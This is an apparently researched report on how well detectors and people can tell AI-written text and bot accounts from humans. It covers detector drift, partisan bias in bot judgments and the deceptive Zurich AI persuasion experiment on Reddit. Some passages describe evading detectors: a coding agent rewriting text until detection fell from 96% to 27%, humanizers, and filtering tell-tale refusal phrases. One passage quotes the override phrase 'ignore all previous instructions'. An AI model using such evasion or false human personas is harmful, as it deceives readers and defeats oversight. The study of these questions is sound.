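If Cyabra's system rarely flags real people, its figure of one in four could be about right or even too low. If it wrongly flags a fifth of human replies, the true share could be a third of that figure. The error rates of earlier tools have varied even more widely than this. Botometer wrongly flagged 0.4% of the members of Congress in one test and 47% in another. Cyabra's system is newer and may be much more accurate, but we can't tell from the published figure.

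The false positive rate matters more because the estimate counts replies. Suppose the system wrongly flags only 5% of real people, but they each post five times as many replies as other people, perhaps because frequent posting looks automated. They would then write about 21% of all human replies, and the true inauthentic share would be near 7% if the system caught 80% of inauthentic replies. Gallwitz and Kreil describe a similar case, a study of the debate over face masks in which Botometer flagged 29 of 500 accounts, and the researchers found that many were just people who tweeted a lot.

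"As many as" one in four also means that the figure is a peak. The share over the whole campaign was presumably lower, and a journalist who quotes the peak as typical will overstate the problem. "Inauthentic" is a broader category than "automated", since it can include fake accounts run by hand. Cyabra's figure therefore doesn't measure how often a bot is writing the comments, which is the question in WSB-TV's headline.

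Cyabra says that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another in the same conversations. This evidence doesn't depend on scoring accounts one at a time, and it makes some organised activity more likely, but hundreds of accounts may not have written a quarter of all replies. Cyabra could make that larger claim much easier to judge by running its system on replies from Georgia voters whose identity it has confirmed and publishing how many it flags.

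## Why do detectors lose accuracy over time?

If Cyabra published its error rates, they would describe only how its system performed on the day of the test. Drift is any later change in machines, people or platforms that makes such figures wrong. AI companies release models that write differently, people change how they write, operators learn what detectors catch, and platforms change their features or stop sharing data. New models and operators who adapt mostly make a detector miss more machines, while changes in human writing mostly make it wrongly flag more people.

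### New models write differently

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested detectors on 23 model versions that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version rewrote the same 4,000 scientific abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. They trained classifiers to tell the rewrites from the originals, and set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

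Classifiers trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. In practice, text from a new model arrives before anyone has trained a detector on it, so the researchers also trained classifiers only on earlier versions from the same company. These still caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. But they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a downloadable model from Meta. For the Meta version before Muse-Glimmer, they had caught over 99%.

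A detector can therefore keep working through several model releases and then fail at the next one. Changes in vocabulary seem to explain much of this pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how much word frequencies differed between versions, on a scale from 0 (identical usage) to 1 (no words in common). The more two versions differed, the worse a classifier trained on one generally did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

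Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Classifiers trained on any of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so an operator who keeps using an old model could escape a detector trained only on new ones. Running 23 specialised classifiers together flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each classifier added its own false positives. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8%, but missed about a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

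Pangram 3.3.2, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The Muse-Glimmer figure is more worrying because a covert operator can run that model privately. Pangram may miss fewer texts that a model writes from scratch. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, an earlier version missed 18% to 36% of abstracts that a model had rewritten, but under 3% of those that a model had written from the article.

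Tests of the same detector on the same new model can disagree. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. A day later, Pangram reported in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026) that its detector had flagged 1,135 of 1,141 samples. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) found that it recognised only 34% of the scientific abstracts they had generated with the model. The two tests used different prompts and kinds of text, which may explain the gap. In May, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that it had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released an update. Ren and colleagues then found that the updated detector performed much better.

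Newer models are not always harder to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that one detector did better on newer models, probably because its training data was more like their output than like that of small models from 2022 and 2023. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a test collection built from successive versions of the same models. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that, on this collection, the AUROC of RADAR, a research detector, changed by at most 0.03 between versions of GPT-4o. The AUROC of a RoBERTa classifier changed by 0.15 between those versions and by 0.55 between versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. RADAR was stable on GPT-4o but not accurate, with an average AUROC of only about 0.78.

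### People change how they write

Chatbots favour certain words, and people seem to pick them up. Written text can't confirm this, because a "delve" in an essay may have come straight from ChatGPT, so researchers turned to unscripted speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes. They forecast each word's use from other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than forecast.

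Use of the word then fell to 15% below the forecast by the end of the data, perhaps because people had learned to associate it with AI, though "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common. In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", during a picture game. Three minutes after the game, participants used the chatbot's word in 58% of their descriptions of new pictures and the other word in 23%.

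Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller effect in 22.1 million words from podcasts. Twenty words typical of chatbots became moderately more common overall after 2022, while their synonyms did not. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, a difference that could be due to chance. That is one extra "delve" in about 730,000 words, which would hardly affect how a detector classifies a 25-word comment.

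Detectors can become much less accurate even without any influence from chatbots, because human language changes. Ren and colleagues showed this by pretending that language models had arrived in 2010. They trained a classifier on human abstracts from that year and AI rewrites of them, then tested it on single sentences from later abstracts. Its false positive rate rose from 14% in 2010 to 27% in 2020. They also tried a widely used method that estimates the share of AI text in a collection from its word frequencies. It estimated that share at 2.3% of sentences in 2010 and 15.1% in 2020, when the true figure was close to zero in both years.

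Better detectors seem less vulnerable to drift. For 2023 to 2025, Ren and colleagues' ordinary classifiers gave an estimate of the rise in AI use more than three times as large as the one from their drift-resistant method, and Pangram's estimate was close to the drift-resistant one. Nobody has ground truth for recent abstracts, so these results can't be checked against it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 14.9% and 8.9%, respectively, of those from 2023 to 2025. AI use is probably the main reason for the increase, but the data can't separate it from false positives.

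### Operators adapt

Once a detector is public, anyone can submit text to it, see the verdict and revise until the text passes. Ren and colleagues had an AI coding agent do this with a set of rewriting instructions, and Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. They also retrained their own classifier after each round on all the text the agent had produced so far. The agent needed more attempts each round but kept succeeding, and in the final round the classifier caught 49% of the AI text.

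Operators can also buy "humanizers", programs that rewrite text to evade detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* put AI-written abstracts through a commercial humanizer, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4% of them. Pangram says its May 2026 update catches twice as many humanized texts as the previous version.

These experiments used scientific abstracts, so they show what a motivated operator could do but don't measure how often influence operations do it. Some adaptation takes no skill, since any operator who has read how Yang and Menczer found the fox8 network can filter out the refusal phrase that gave it away.

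### Platforms change features and close access

Account detectors depend on what a platform displays and shares. In one of the datasets that Hays and colleagues audited, Twitter's verification badge was a strong sign of a human account. In 2023 Twitter withdrew the badges it had given to notable accounts and made the badge mainly a benefit of paid subscriptions. A detector that had learned to treat verified accounts as human would now classify a bot as human if its operator paid for a badge.

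A detector can stop working altogether when a platform closes access to its data. Botometer, whose scores were unstable even when it had free access to Twitter, needed each account's latest tweets. After Twitter ended free access in 2023, Botometer could provide only scores based on data from before June of that year. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. These closures also make drift harder to measure, because outsiders can no longer collect new posts to test old detectors on.

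### How drift creates a false trend

Suppose machines write 2% of the posts on a forum, and a detector catches 90% of those posts. Its false positive rate was 1% when an analyst measured it, but has since risen unnoticed to 3%.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True machine-made share | 2% | 2% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Flagged share | 2.8% | 4.7% |
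| Estimate that assumes a 1% false positive rate | 2.0% | 4.2% |

The analyst's only mistake is not remeasuring the false positive rate. With the old rate of 1%, the usual correction gives (4.7% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 4.2%, so the analyst reports that AI posts have doubled, although nothing about them has changed. The detector's precision has also fallen from 65% to 38%, so most flagged posts now come from people.

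In this example, each unnoticed percentage point of false positives adds about 1.1 points to the estimate. That error could account for about half of a 2% estimate but would barely affect a 40% estimate.

Drift can also hide a real increase in machine-generated posts. If their share doubled from 2% to 4% while the detector's true positive rate fell from 90% to 45% and its false positive rate stayed at 1%, the detector would still flag about 2.8% of posts, and the analyst would report no change.

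### AI text on Medium, Quora and Reddit

The best-known time series for social media comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* They collected about 2.4 million Medium articles, Quora answers, and Reddit comments posted from January 2022 to October 2024 (July 2024 for Reddit). They trained a detector on human posts from 2018 to 2021 and on text from 12 language models, then measured how many of the collected posts it flagged each month.

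| Platform | Posts | Flagged in January 2022 | Highest month | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1,170,821 | 1.8% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Quora | 245,131 | 2.1% | 39.0% (August 2023) | About 20% |
| Reddit | 982,440 | 1.3% | About 3% | 2.5% |

The share of Medium articles flagged as AI-generated rose too quickly for drift in human writing to explain it. It stayed near 1.8% until November 2022, reached 10.2% in December, just after ChatGPT's release, and was 30.2% by July 2023. If the detector caught 95% of AI text and its false positive rate stayed at 1.8%, the true share in October 2024 was about 38%. If the false positive rate had risen to 10%, the true share was still about 32%. These figures include articles that AI polished as well as ones it wrote, so they don't show how many Medium accounts were machine-generated participants.

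Reddit's rise is small enough that detector drift could explain it. With the same 95% assumption, the corrected AI share in July 2024 is about 1.2%, but it would be zero if the false positive rate had risen from 1.3% to 2.5%. Sun and colleagues measured that rate only once, on posts from before ChatGPT. They found 1.7% for Reddit, but the detector flagged only about 1.3% of comments for most of 2022, so their measurement didn't quite fit even the early months of the series. Dutta and colleagues, comparing 2019 with 2024, also found that one detector's flag rate on a Reddit forum can move by several percentage points.

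Some of the increase on Reddit seems to have been real, since most of it came within three months of ChatGPT's release. But the finding that AI comments nearly doubled on Reddit is much weaker than the finding that AI articles became common on Medium. The researchers also excluded posts under 150 characters, so the data provide little evidence about the short replies that make up most arguments.

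The fall on Quora raises the opposite problem, because the detector may have begun to miss newer models. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that Quora users tried the company's own AI service, Poe, and lost interest. If missed detections explained the whole fall, the detector's true positive rate would have had to drop from 95% to about 47%. That seems unlikely, as its accuracy was at least 92% on nine models outside the training data, and its flags on Medium peaked in the months when Quora's were lowest. The study's summary gives Quora's increase as 2.06% to 38.95% but leaves out the later fall.

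### How researchers and vendors monitor drift

Researchers can check a detector's false positive rate on human text from before 2022, but the mix of texts can also change. In the web archives that Visokay and colleagues sampled, pages of 300 words or more rose from 49% to 54% of the total between 2019 and 2026. Detectors catch more AI text on longer pages, so the share of pages flagged could have risen even if AI use had not. Their correction accounts for page length, but it still relies on assumptions about how much error rates have changed since 2021.

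Measuring a detector's true positive rate requires fresh samples from each new model. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest first comparing a new model's vocabulary with that of earlier versions to decide which releases need a full retest. Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose models as detectors on 200 stories that people had published or AI models had generated after the detectors' training ended. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged these stories about as well as they judged older fiction. This is good evidence that they had not simply memorised the answers, although the AI-written stories came from the same two models.

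After a retest, developers can retrain the detector, move its threshold or both. Pangram released version 3.2 on 27 February 2026 (Thai, 2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*) and version 3.3 on 13 May, followed by two small fixes within a week. GPT-5.4 came out a week after version 3.2, and version 3.3, the update meant to catch it, came about ten weeks later. The 23 model versions that Nakajima and Mizuno studied came from only three companies, which together released one every seven weeks on average.

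Detectors are updated frequently, so published error rates quickly go out of date. Pangram withdrew version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so nobody can rerun the test in which it missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Its successor catches 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text on the company's own benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Given the conflicting results on GPT-5.4, those figures need outside tests on other kinds of text. Academic researchers often measure error rates once, as Sun and colleagues did, and apply them to years of posts.

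Ren and colleagues propose a detector that adapts to the texts it receives. They train it on known human writing and a batch of new, unlabelled texts. Texts from the same new model tend to resemble one another, so the detector can learn to recognise them as a group. In the final round against the coding agent, this method caught 99% of AI text, compared with 49% for the ordinary classifier. It needs enough similar AI texts in the batch, so it would help less with a few machine comments in a busy forum.

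Adapting to changes in human writing is harder. A version trained on known AI text kept its false positive rate at about 10% from 2010 to 2020 but was worse at catching AI text. Ren and colleagues asked companies in the field how they would obtain recent writing that is certainly human, and the only known solution was to pay people to write under supervision. That writing would differ from what people post unsupervised.

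## Can people tell whether they are talking to a machine?

Most people who suspect a machine in an online argument decide by reading the reply, and perhaps asking a question, without ever running a detector. Researchers test this ability mainly by having people chat with partners they can't see or sort finished texts into human-written and AI-written. Accuracy in these tests ranges from worse than guessing to almost perfect.

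### Live conversation

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known conversation test in 1950. In its three-party form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which one is the person. A judge who can't tell them apart will pick the machine about half the time.

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 of these games with 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each game lasted up to five minutes. Some models received an instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others were also told to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later round with 205 new participants, every game lasted 15 minutes.

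| AI system | Persona | Length of game | Judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

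Judges usually recognised ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, so they were not just guessing at random. But against GPT-4.5 with a persona, they identified the real person in only 27% of games, which is worse than chance. Tripling the length of the game did not improve their accuracy.

A machine can seem more human than people do because judges can only compare each partner with their own ideas of a person and a machine. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from AI. GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, while the human participants had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been given the same instructions.

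The judges knew that one partner was a machine and could question both, which gave them an advantage over someone reading a forum. But a forum reader can look at an account's history, and the judges couldn't.

Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) read whole Reddit discussions and correctly told real ones from AI-generated ones 61% of the time. Longer discussions gave them no significant advantage. Machines are somewhat easier to recognise by voice. Human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time, while nine AI models acting as judges averaged 45%.

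### Shared background and good questions

The students in Jones and Bergen's games were somewhat better than the Prolific participants at telling the human from the machine, perhaps because they shared a community and could ask about campus life. But they still judged GPT-4.5 with a persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human 69% of the time.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finns to do better because Finnish makes up little of models' training text and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In May 2026, 36 people questioned a hidden person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, the result is consistent with a true success rate of about 35% to 67%, so the test rules out a strong Finnish advantage but not a modest one.

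For this test, ChatGPT wrote its own role instructions after reading the description of the experiment that the human participants received. GPT-4.5 had failed without a persona written by researchers. Operators may therefore no longer need to be good at inventing believable characters.

Segersven and Henttonen also recorded judges' reasons for their decisions. Judges who relied on style, mostly on colloquial language, were wrong more often than right. One of them took a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna" as signs of a human author. Judges did better when they tested for known weaknesses of language models. In Jones and Bergen's study, most judges made small talk, but the most accurate ones typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions with phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried this, and those who did may simply have been more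 skilled. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models are trained on so much text about them.

These techniques require taking part in the conversation, so someone reading an argument between two strangers can't use them. Asking a human opponent to ignore all previous instructions will probably offend them.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges who knew the person being imitated, which should be the greatest advantage a judge can have. The system imitated a member of the research team, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with both the system and the real person, and identified the real person in 13 of 20 games. In another ten games, the system competed against a human friend who was also imitating that person, and judges chose the system seven times. Neither result differs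 reliably from chance, and 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of anything from 43% to 82%. Friends may be reasonably good at recognising the real person, but they sometimes get it wrong.

### People who edit AI writing for a living

People who work with AI text every day are much better at detecting it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether a human or a model had written English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. For each human-written article, a model had written another with the same title and subtitle.

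Four of the first five freelancers performed close to chance. They flagged 57% of the AI articles as machine-written, but also 52% of the human ones, while reporting high confidence. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text daily, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who all did about as well on the same articles.

These five experts then judged 300 articles, half of them AI-written, including some that a model had paraphrased or rewritten to seem more human. Their majority vote missed one AI article and wrongly flagged none of the 150 human ones, though with a sample that size the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. Only the commercial detector Pangram did comparably well.

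The experts looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic conclusions. They noticed that human journalists repeat "says" where a model switches to verbs like "notes" or "explains". The four non-experts treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and assumed that people write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true.

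Jones and Bergen found that frequent chatbot users judged conversations no better than anyone else, which seems to contradict this. But some of the four non-experts also used language models, though not for writing. People probably learn less about a chatbot's prose by asking it for recipes than by regularly correcting its drafts.

Voting also hid large differences between the experts, who individually caught 59% to 97% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 1% to 12% of the human ones. The weakest expert did well until OpenAI's o1-pro appeared, then caught 17% of its articles and none of those it had rewritten to sound human. This expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, as the Finnish judges had.

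### Why this skill may not carry over to short replies

Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and there are good reasons not to assume that their findings apply to them. The simplest is that posts are short. Suppose AI writing contains one giveaway per 100 words on average, scattered at random. A 700-word article would contain about seven, and the chance of it containing none would be below one in 1,000. A 25-word reply would contain none 78% of the time, so even a reader who never overlooks a giveaway would find nothing in most replies.

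A two-sentence reply also lacks some of the experts' best clues, such as a formulaic structure, a concluding paragraph and the frequency of "says" across a series of quotations.

The articles also came from models that were given a title, a target length and a publication to write for. An operator who wants to pass as a Reddit user can give the model a persona or fine-tune it on real posts. The operator can also easily ask for slang and small mistakes, which readers tend to take as signs of a human writer. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko tested 250 readers on single tweets. The readers did only slightly better than chance, but they had not been chosen for their experience with AI writing.

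Pooling an account's posts helps detectors and might also help an expert, since 28 replies of 25 words contain as much text as a 700-word article. But few people read that many old comments before replying to a new one.

### The r/changemyview experiment

The University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview put AI accounts among people who had no reason to expect them. The forum had 3.8 million users in 2025 (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). A person who starts a discussion there can award a "delta" to a comment that changed or seriously challenged their view.

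*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and that the researchers reviewed the AI's comments before posting them. They used 34 accounts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the personas included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

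PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the researchers found the AI comments three to six times more persuasive than people's. That comparison doesn't measure the quality of the arguments alone, because a false claim to be an abuse survivor can give a comment authority that an honest commenter lacks, and the researchers could hold back weak comments before anyone saw them. The university said the results would not be published, which makes the size of the advantage hard to check. The 137 deltas are still good evidence that AI comments can persuade people in a real forum.

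Forum members did not expose the experiment. The moderators learned of it when the researchers emailed them, and announced it to the community on 26 April 2025. Some members may have had suspicions, but asking them at the time would have revealed the experiment, so there is no figure for how many did. Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without notifying the account holders, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's report. The filters look for spam, so the accounts' behaviour may have triggered them, rather than any sign that an AI wrote the comments.

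The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. But in an email to the moderators, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The moderators objected that they had helped more than a dozen research teams and that OpenAI had studied persuasion using an offline archive of the forum. Researchers can use an archive to compare arguments without deceiving anyone, but it can't show how people respond when they believe a stranger is confiding in them. The Zurich researchers wanted to study that response, so they posted comments describing invented traumas to people who had not agreed to take part.

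In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, written for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical without reservation. The university at first stood by its approval of the study and said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later said it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company prepared formal legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

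### Poor discrimination and a shifted threshold

Someone who often misjudges accounts may be unable to tell people from machines, or may be able to but be too willing or too reluctant to call an account a bot. Signal detection theory separates these two problems. Psychologists also use it to study belief in false news, as in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*

Suppose a reader forms an impression of how machine-like each account seems. The reader's discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression that machines make and the average impression that people make, measured in standard deviations. The reader also has a threshold, as a detector does, above which an account counts as a bot. If the impressions follow bell curves,

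d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. The non-experts in Russell and colleagues' first experiment had a d′ of about 0.1, so they saw almost no difference between the two kinds of article. The experts had a d′ of about 3.2.

The table shows a reader with a d′ of 1, which is modest, at three different thresholds.

| Threshold | Machines recognised | People wrongly called machines | Accuracy if half the accounts are machines |
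|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Suspicious | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| Trusting | 50% | 16% | 67% |

A reader who is suspicious of opponents and trusting towards allies will be right 67% of the time about each group, but will wrongly accuse three times as many human opponents as human allies of being machines. Accuracy alone would not reveal this bias. If only 2% of the opponents' accounts are machines, about 97% of the accusations against opponents will be false.

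In a three-party Turing test, judges must choose between two partners, so suspecting everyone does not help, and the test measures how well they can tell people from machines. Online, people judge one partner at a time, so their accuracy also depends on how readily they suspect a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted with either a person or a bot and then guessed which it was. Players were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when their partner was a bot, which suggests that they leaned towards answering "human".

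People can also grow more suspicious over time. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied a year of activity on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge whether images and videos are genuine. When the person posting already knew the answer, the community's verdict was right 72% of the time. The community mistook genuine material for AI more often than the reverse, and this bias increased over the year as members grew more suspicious. Images differ from comments, but readers who keep hearing about AI text could well become quicker to judge comments as AI in the same way.

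### Judging opponents and allies

*Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023) reports four studies that surveyed 1,986 Americans. In the first two, Democrats and Republicans rated political tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot).

| Tweets | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, liberal | 3.17 | 3.69 |
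| Study 1, conservative | 4.39 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, liberal | 3.39 | 3.70 |
| Study 2, conservative | 4.17 | 3.85 |

Supporters of each party rated the other side's tweets as more bot-like than that side's own supporters did. Half the tweets in the second study came from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and the other half came from accounts that Botometer scored as very likely human. Participants had some ability to tell the two kinds apart, rating the Russian tweets as more bot-like (4.26 against 3.29). The partisan gap was about 0.3 points for both kinds, smaller than the difference of almost a full point between them. Party loyalty therefore shifted people's threshold for seeing a tweet as bot-like without changing how well they distinguished the two kinds.

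It is doubtful that the Russian tweets were "bot tweets", because the agency used people to run its accounts in 2016. Botometer is also weak evidence that an account is human. Participants may have been recognising the style of propaganda rather than automation. These problems don't affect the partisan gap, since participants from both parties rated the same tweets.

Democrats clearly rated conservative tweets as more bot-like than liberal ones, while Republicans rated the two about equally. Republicans may be less biased, or the conservative tweets in these sets may have looked more bot-like, which would widen the gap in Democrats' ratings and hide a bias in Republicans' ratings. In the third study, participants rated tweets that called the 2016 or the 2020 presidential election fraudulent, from 0 (definitely humans) to 100 (definitely bots). Democrats rated the pro-Trump tweets of 2020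 at 59 and Republicans rated them at 43, but the parties did not differ significantly on the pro-Clinton tweets of 2016.

*Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2020) found a similar imbalance when 656 participants tried to tell real Twitter users from bots with partisan personas. Conservative profiles caused the most confusion. Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people, and Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots. One would expect this pattern if the parties had different thresholds for calling the same profile a bot. Republicans also did worse overall, so different thresholds may not be the whole explanation.

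In *Disagree?* (2021), 151 people judged 24 Twitter accounts. Disagreeing with an account made it seem more bot-like only to participants who were more familiar with Twitter. Experience helped the editors in Russell and colleagues' study, but here it may have made people more confident without making them more skilled. Bot-checking software might not help either. Participants mostly used it to confirm an opinion they had already formed, according to a press release from the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021).

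The same press release quotes Magdalena Wischnewski, one of the researchers, as saying that few users were likely to fall for bots in direct contact, because a convincing bot must seem human and share the user's opinions, and few bots did both. That was reasonable in 2021, but AI accounts on r/changemyview have since won deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, by arguing against what people had posted.

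These experiments on partisan bias all took place before language models could hold a political argument convincingly. Schweitzer and colleagues argue that people find it easier to reach the conclusion they want when the evidence is ambiguous. If so, the bias may be stronger now, because a fluent reply gives readers less evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The fourth study tested how a bot label affects people's judgment of a message. Democrats read a tweet praising the Republican senator Ted Cruz, and Republicans read one praising Joe Biden. Half of the 500 participants learned that a person had posted the tweet, and the other half that a bot had. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the message averaged 3.0 when participants thought a person had posted it and 1.7 when they thought a bot had. They also thought the bot's message deserved to be taken less seriously, by a similar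 margin. The bot group had first seen several identical copies of the tweet, so some of the drop may be a reaction to spam. But both groups rated the same words, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much participants disliked the other party.

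## How are accusations of being a bot used in argument?

People trust a message less when they believe a bot posted it, so calling an opponent a bot can discredit them whether or not the accusation is true. *You Are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2024) was the first large-scale study of such accusations on Twitter. One aim was to find out whether accusations could supply the ground truth that bot researchers lack.

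### From description to insult

Assenmacher and colleagues collected English-language Twitter replies from April 2007 to December 2022 that contained the word "bot", leaving out those in which it appeared only in a username. Many of the remaining 22.3 million were not accusations, since people also discuss bots or joke about being one. Two annotators labelled 2,000 replies, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model on those labels to sort the rest. Its precision and true positive rate were both above 92% on replies it had not seen. It classified about 9.1 million replies, from 2.4 million accounts, as accusations.

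Accusations made up an average of 17.4% of each year's "bot" replies before 2017 and 46.3% from 2017 onwards. The meaning of the word changed at about the same time. In a model that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, the closest words to "bot" until 2016 included "software", "script" and "program". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and "Russian" and "shill" joined them in 2018.

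Accusations also became more hostile. Their scores from a program that rates the toxicity of text rose sharply from 2015 until about 2017, then levelled off. Scores for ordinary replies stayed low and stable throughout, so a general increase in hostility on Twitter doesn't explain the rise.

In the early years, people mostly accused accounts that behaved like software. Some had posted "follow me i follow you" over and over, and others belonged to companies that answered every complaint with the same request for a private message. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about politics, including the contest between Trump and Biden and the argument over vaccines. In another large group, people were calling each other bots.

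Assenmacher and colleagues describe the new use as dehumanisation, the psychological term for treating someone as less than human. Calling an opponent a bot, unlike calling them a liar, denies that there is a person with an opinion to answer. The researchers connect the change to the aftermath of the 2016 US election, when the media and academics began to pay much more attention to bots. The timing fits, but they didn't test that explanation.

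The researchers also looked at who accused whom in 1,540 pairs where both people said they lived in the United States. They estimated each person's politics from the political accounts that person followed. Most accusers leaned left and most of the accused leaned right. People on the right seldom accused each other, while people on the left did so more often. The researchers build on Halperin (2021), who read 525 comments about bots on Israeli politicians' Facebook pages and found commenters using "bot" to belittle right-wingers.

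These findings could mean that left-leaning users were more willing to make false accusations, or that more of the automated accounts they met were on the right. News coverage after 2016 had also linked bots with support for Trump, which would make people quicker to suspect his supporters of being bots. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing which of the accused accounts were automated.

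### Why accusations make poor training data

Assenmacher and colleagues tested whether an account is more likely to be a bot when many people independently call it one. For 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly accused, they compared the number of accusers with the account's Botometer score. The correlation was weak before 2017 (0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and negligible afterwards (0.08). In the early years, accounts with more than three accusers mostly scored between 0.6 and 1, but later, accounts with many accusers had high and low scores alike.

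Botometer is unreliable, so a low score doesn't show that the accused account belonged to a person. Missing data also probably make the accusers look less accurate than they were. In more than a third of the direct accusations, the accused tweet or account had disappeared by the time the researchers collected the data. Twitter suspended many bots, so the missing cases presumably include some of the best-founded accusations.

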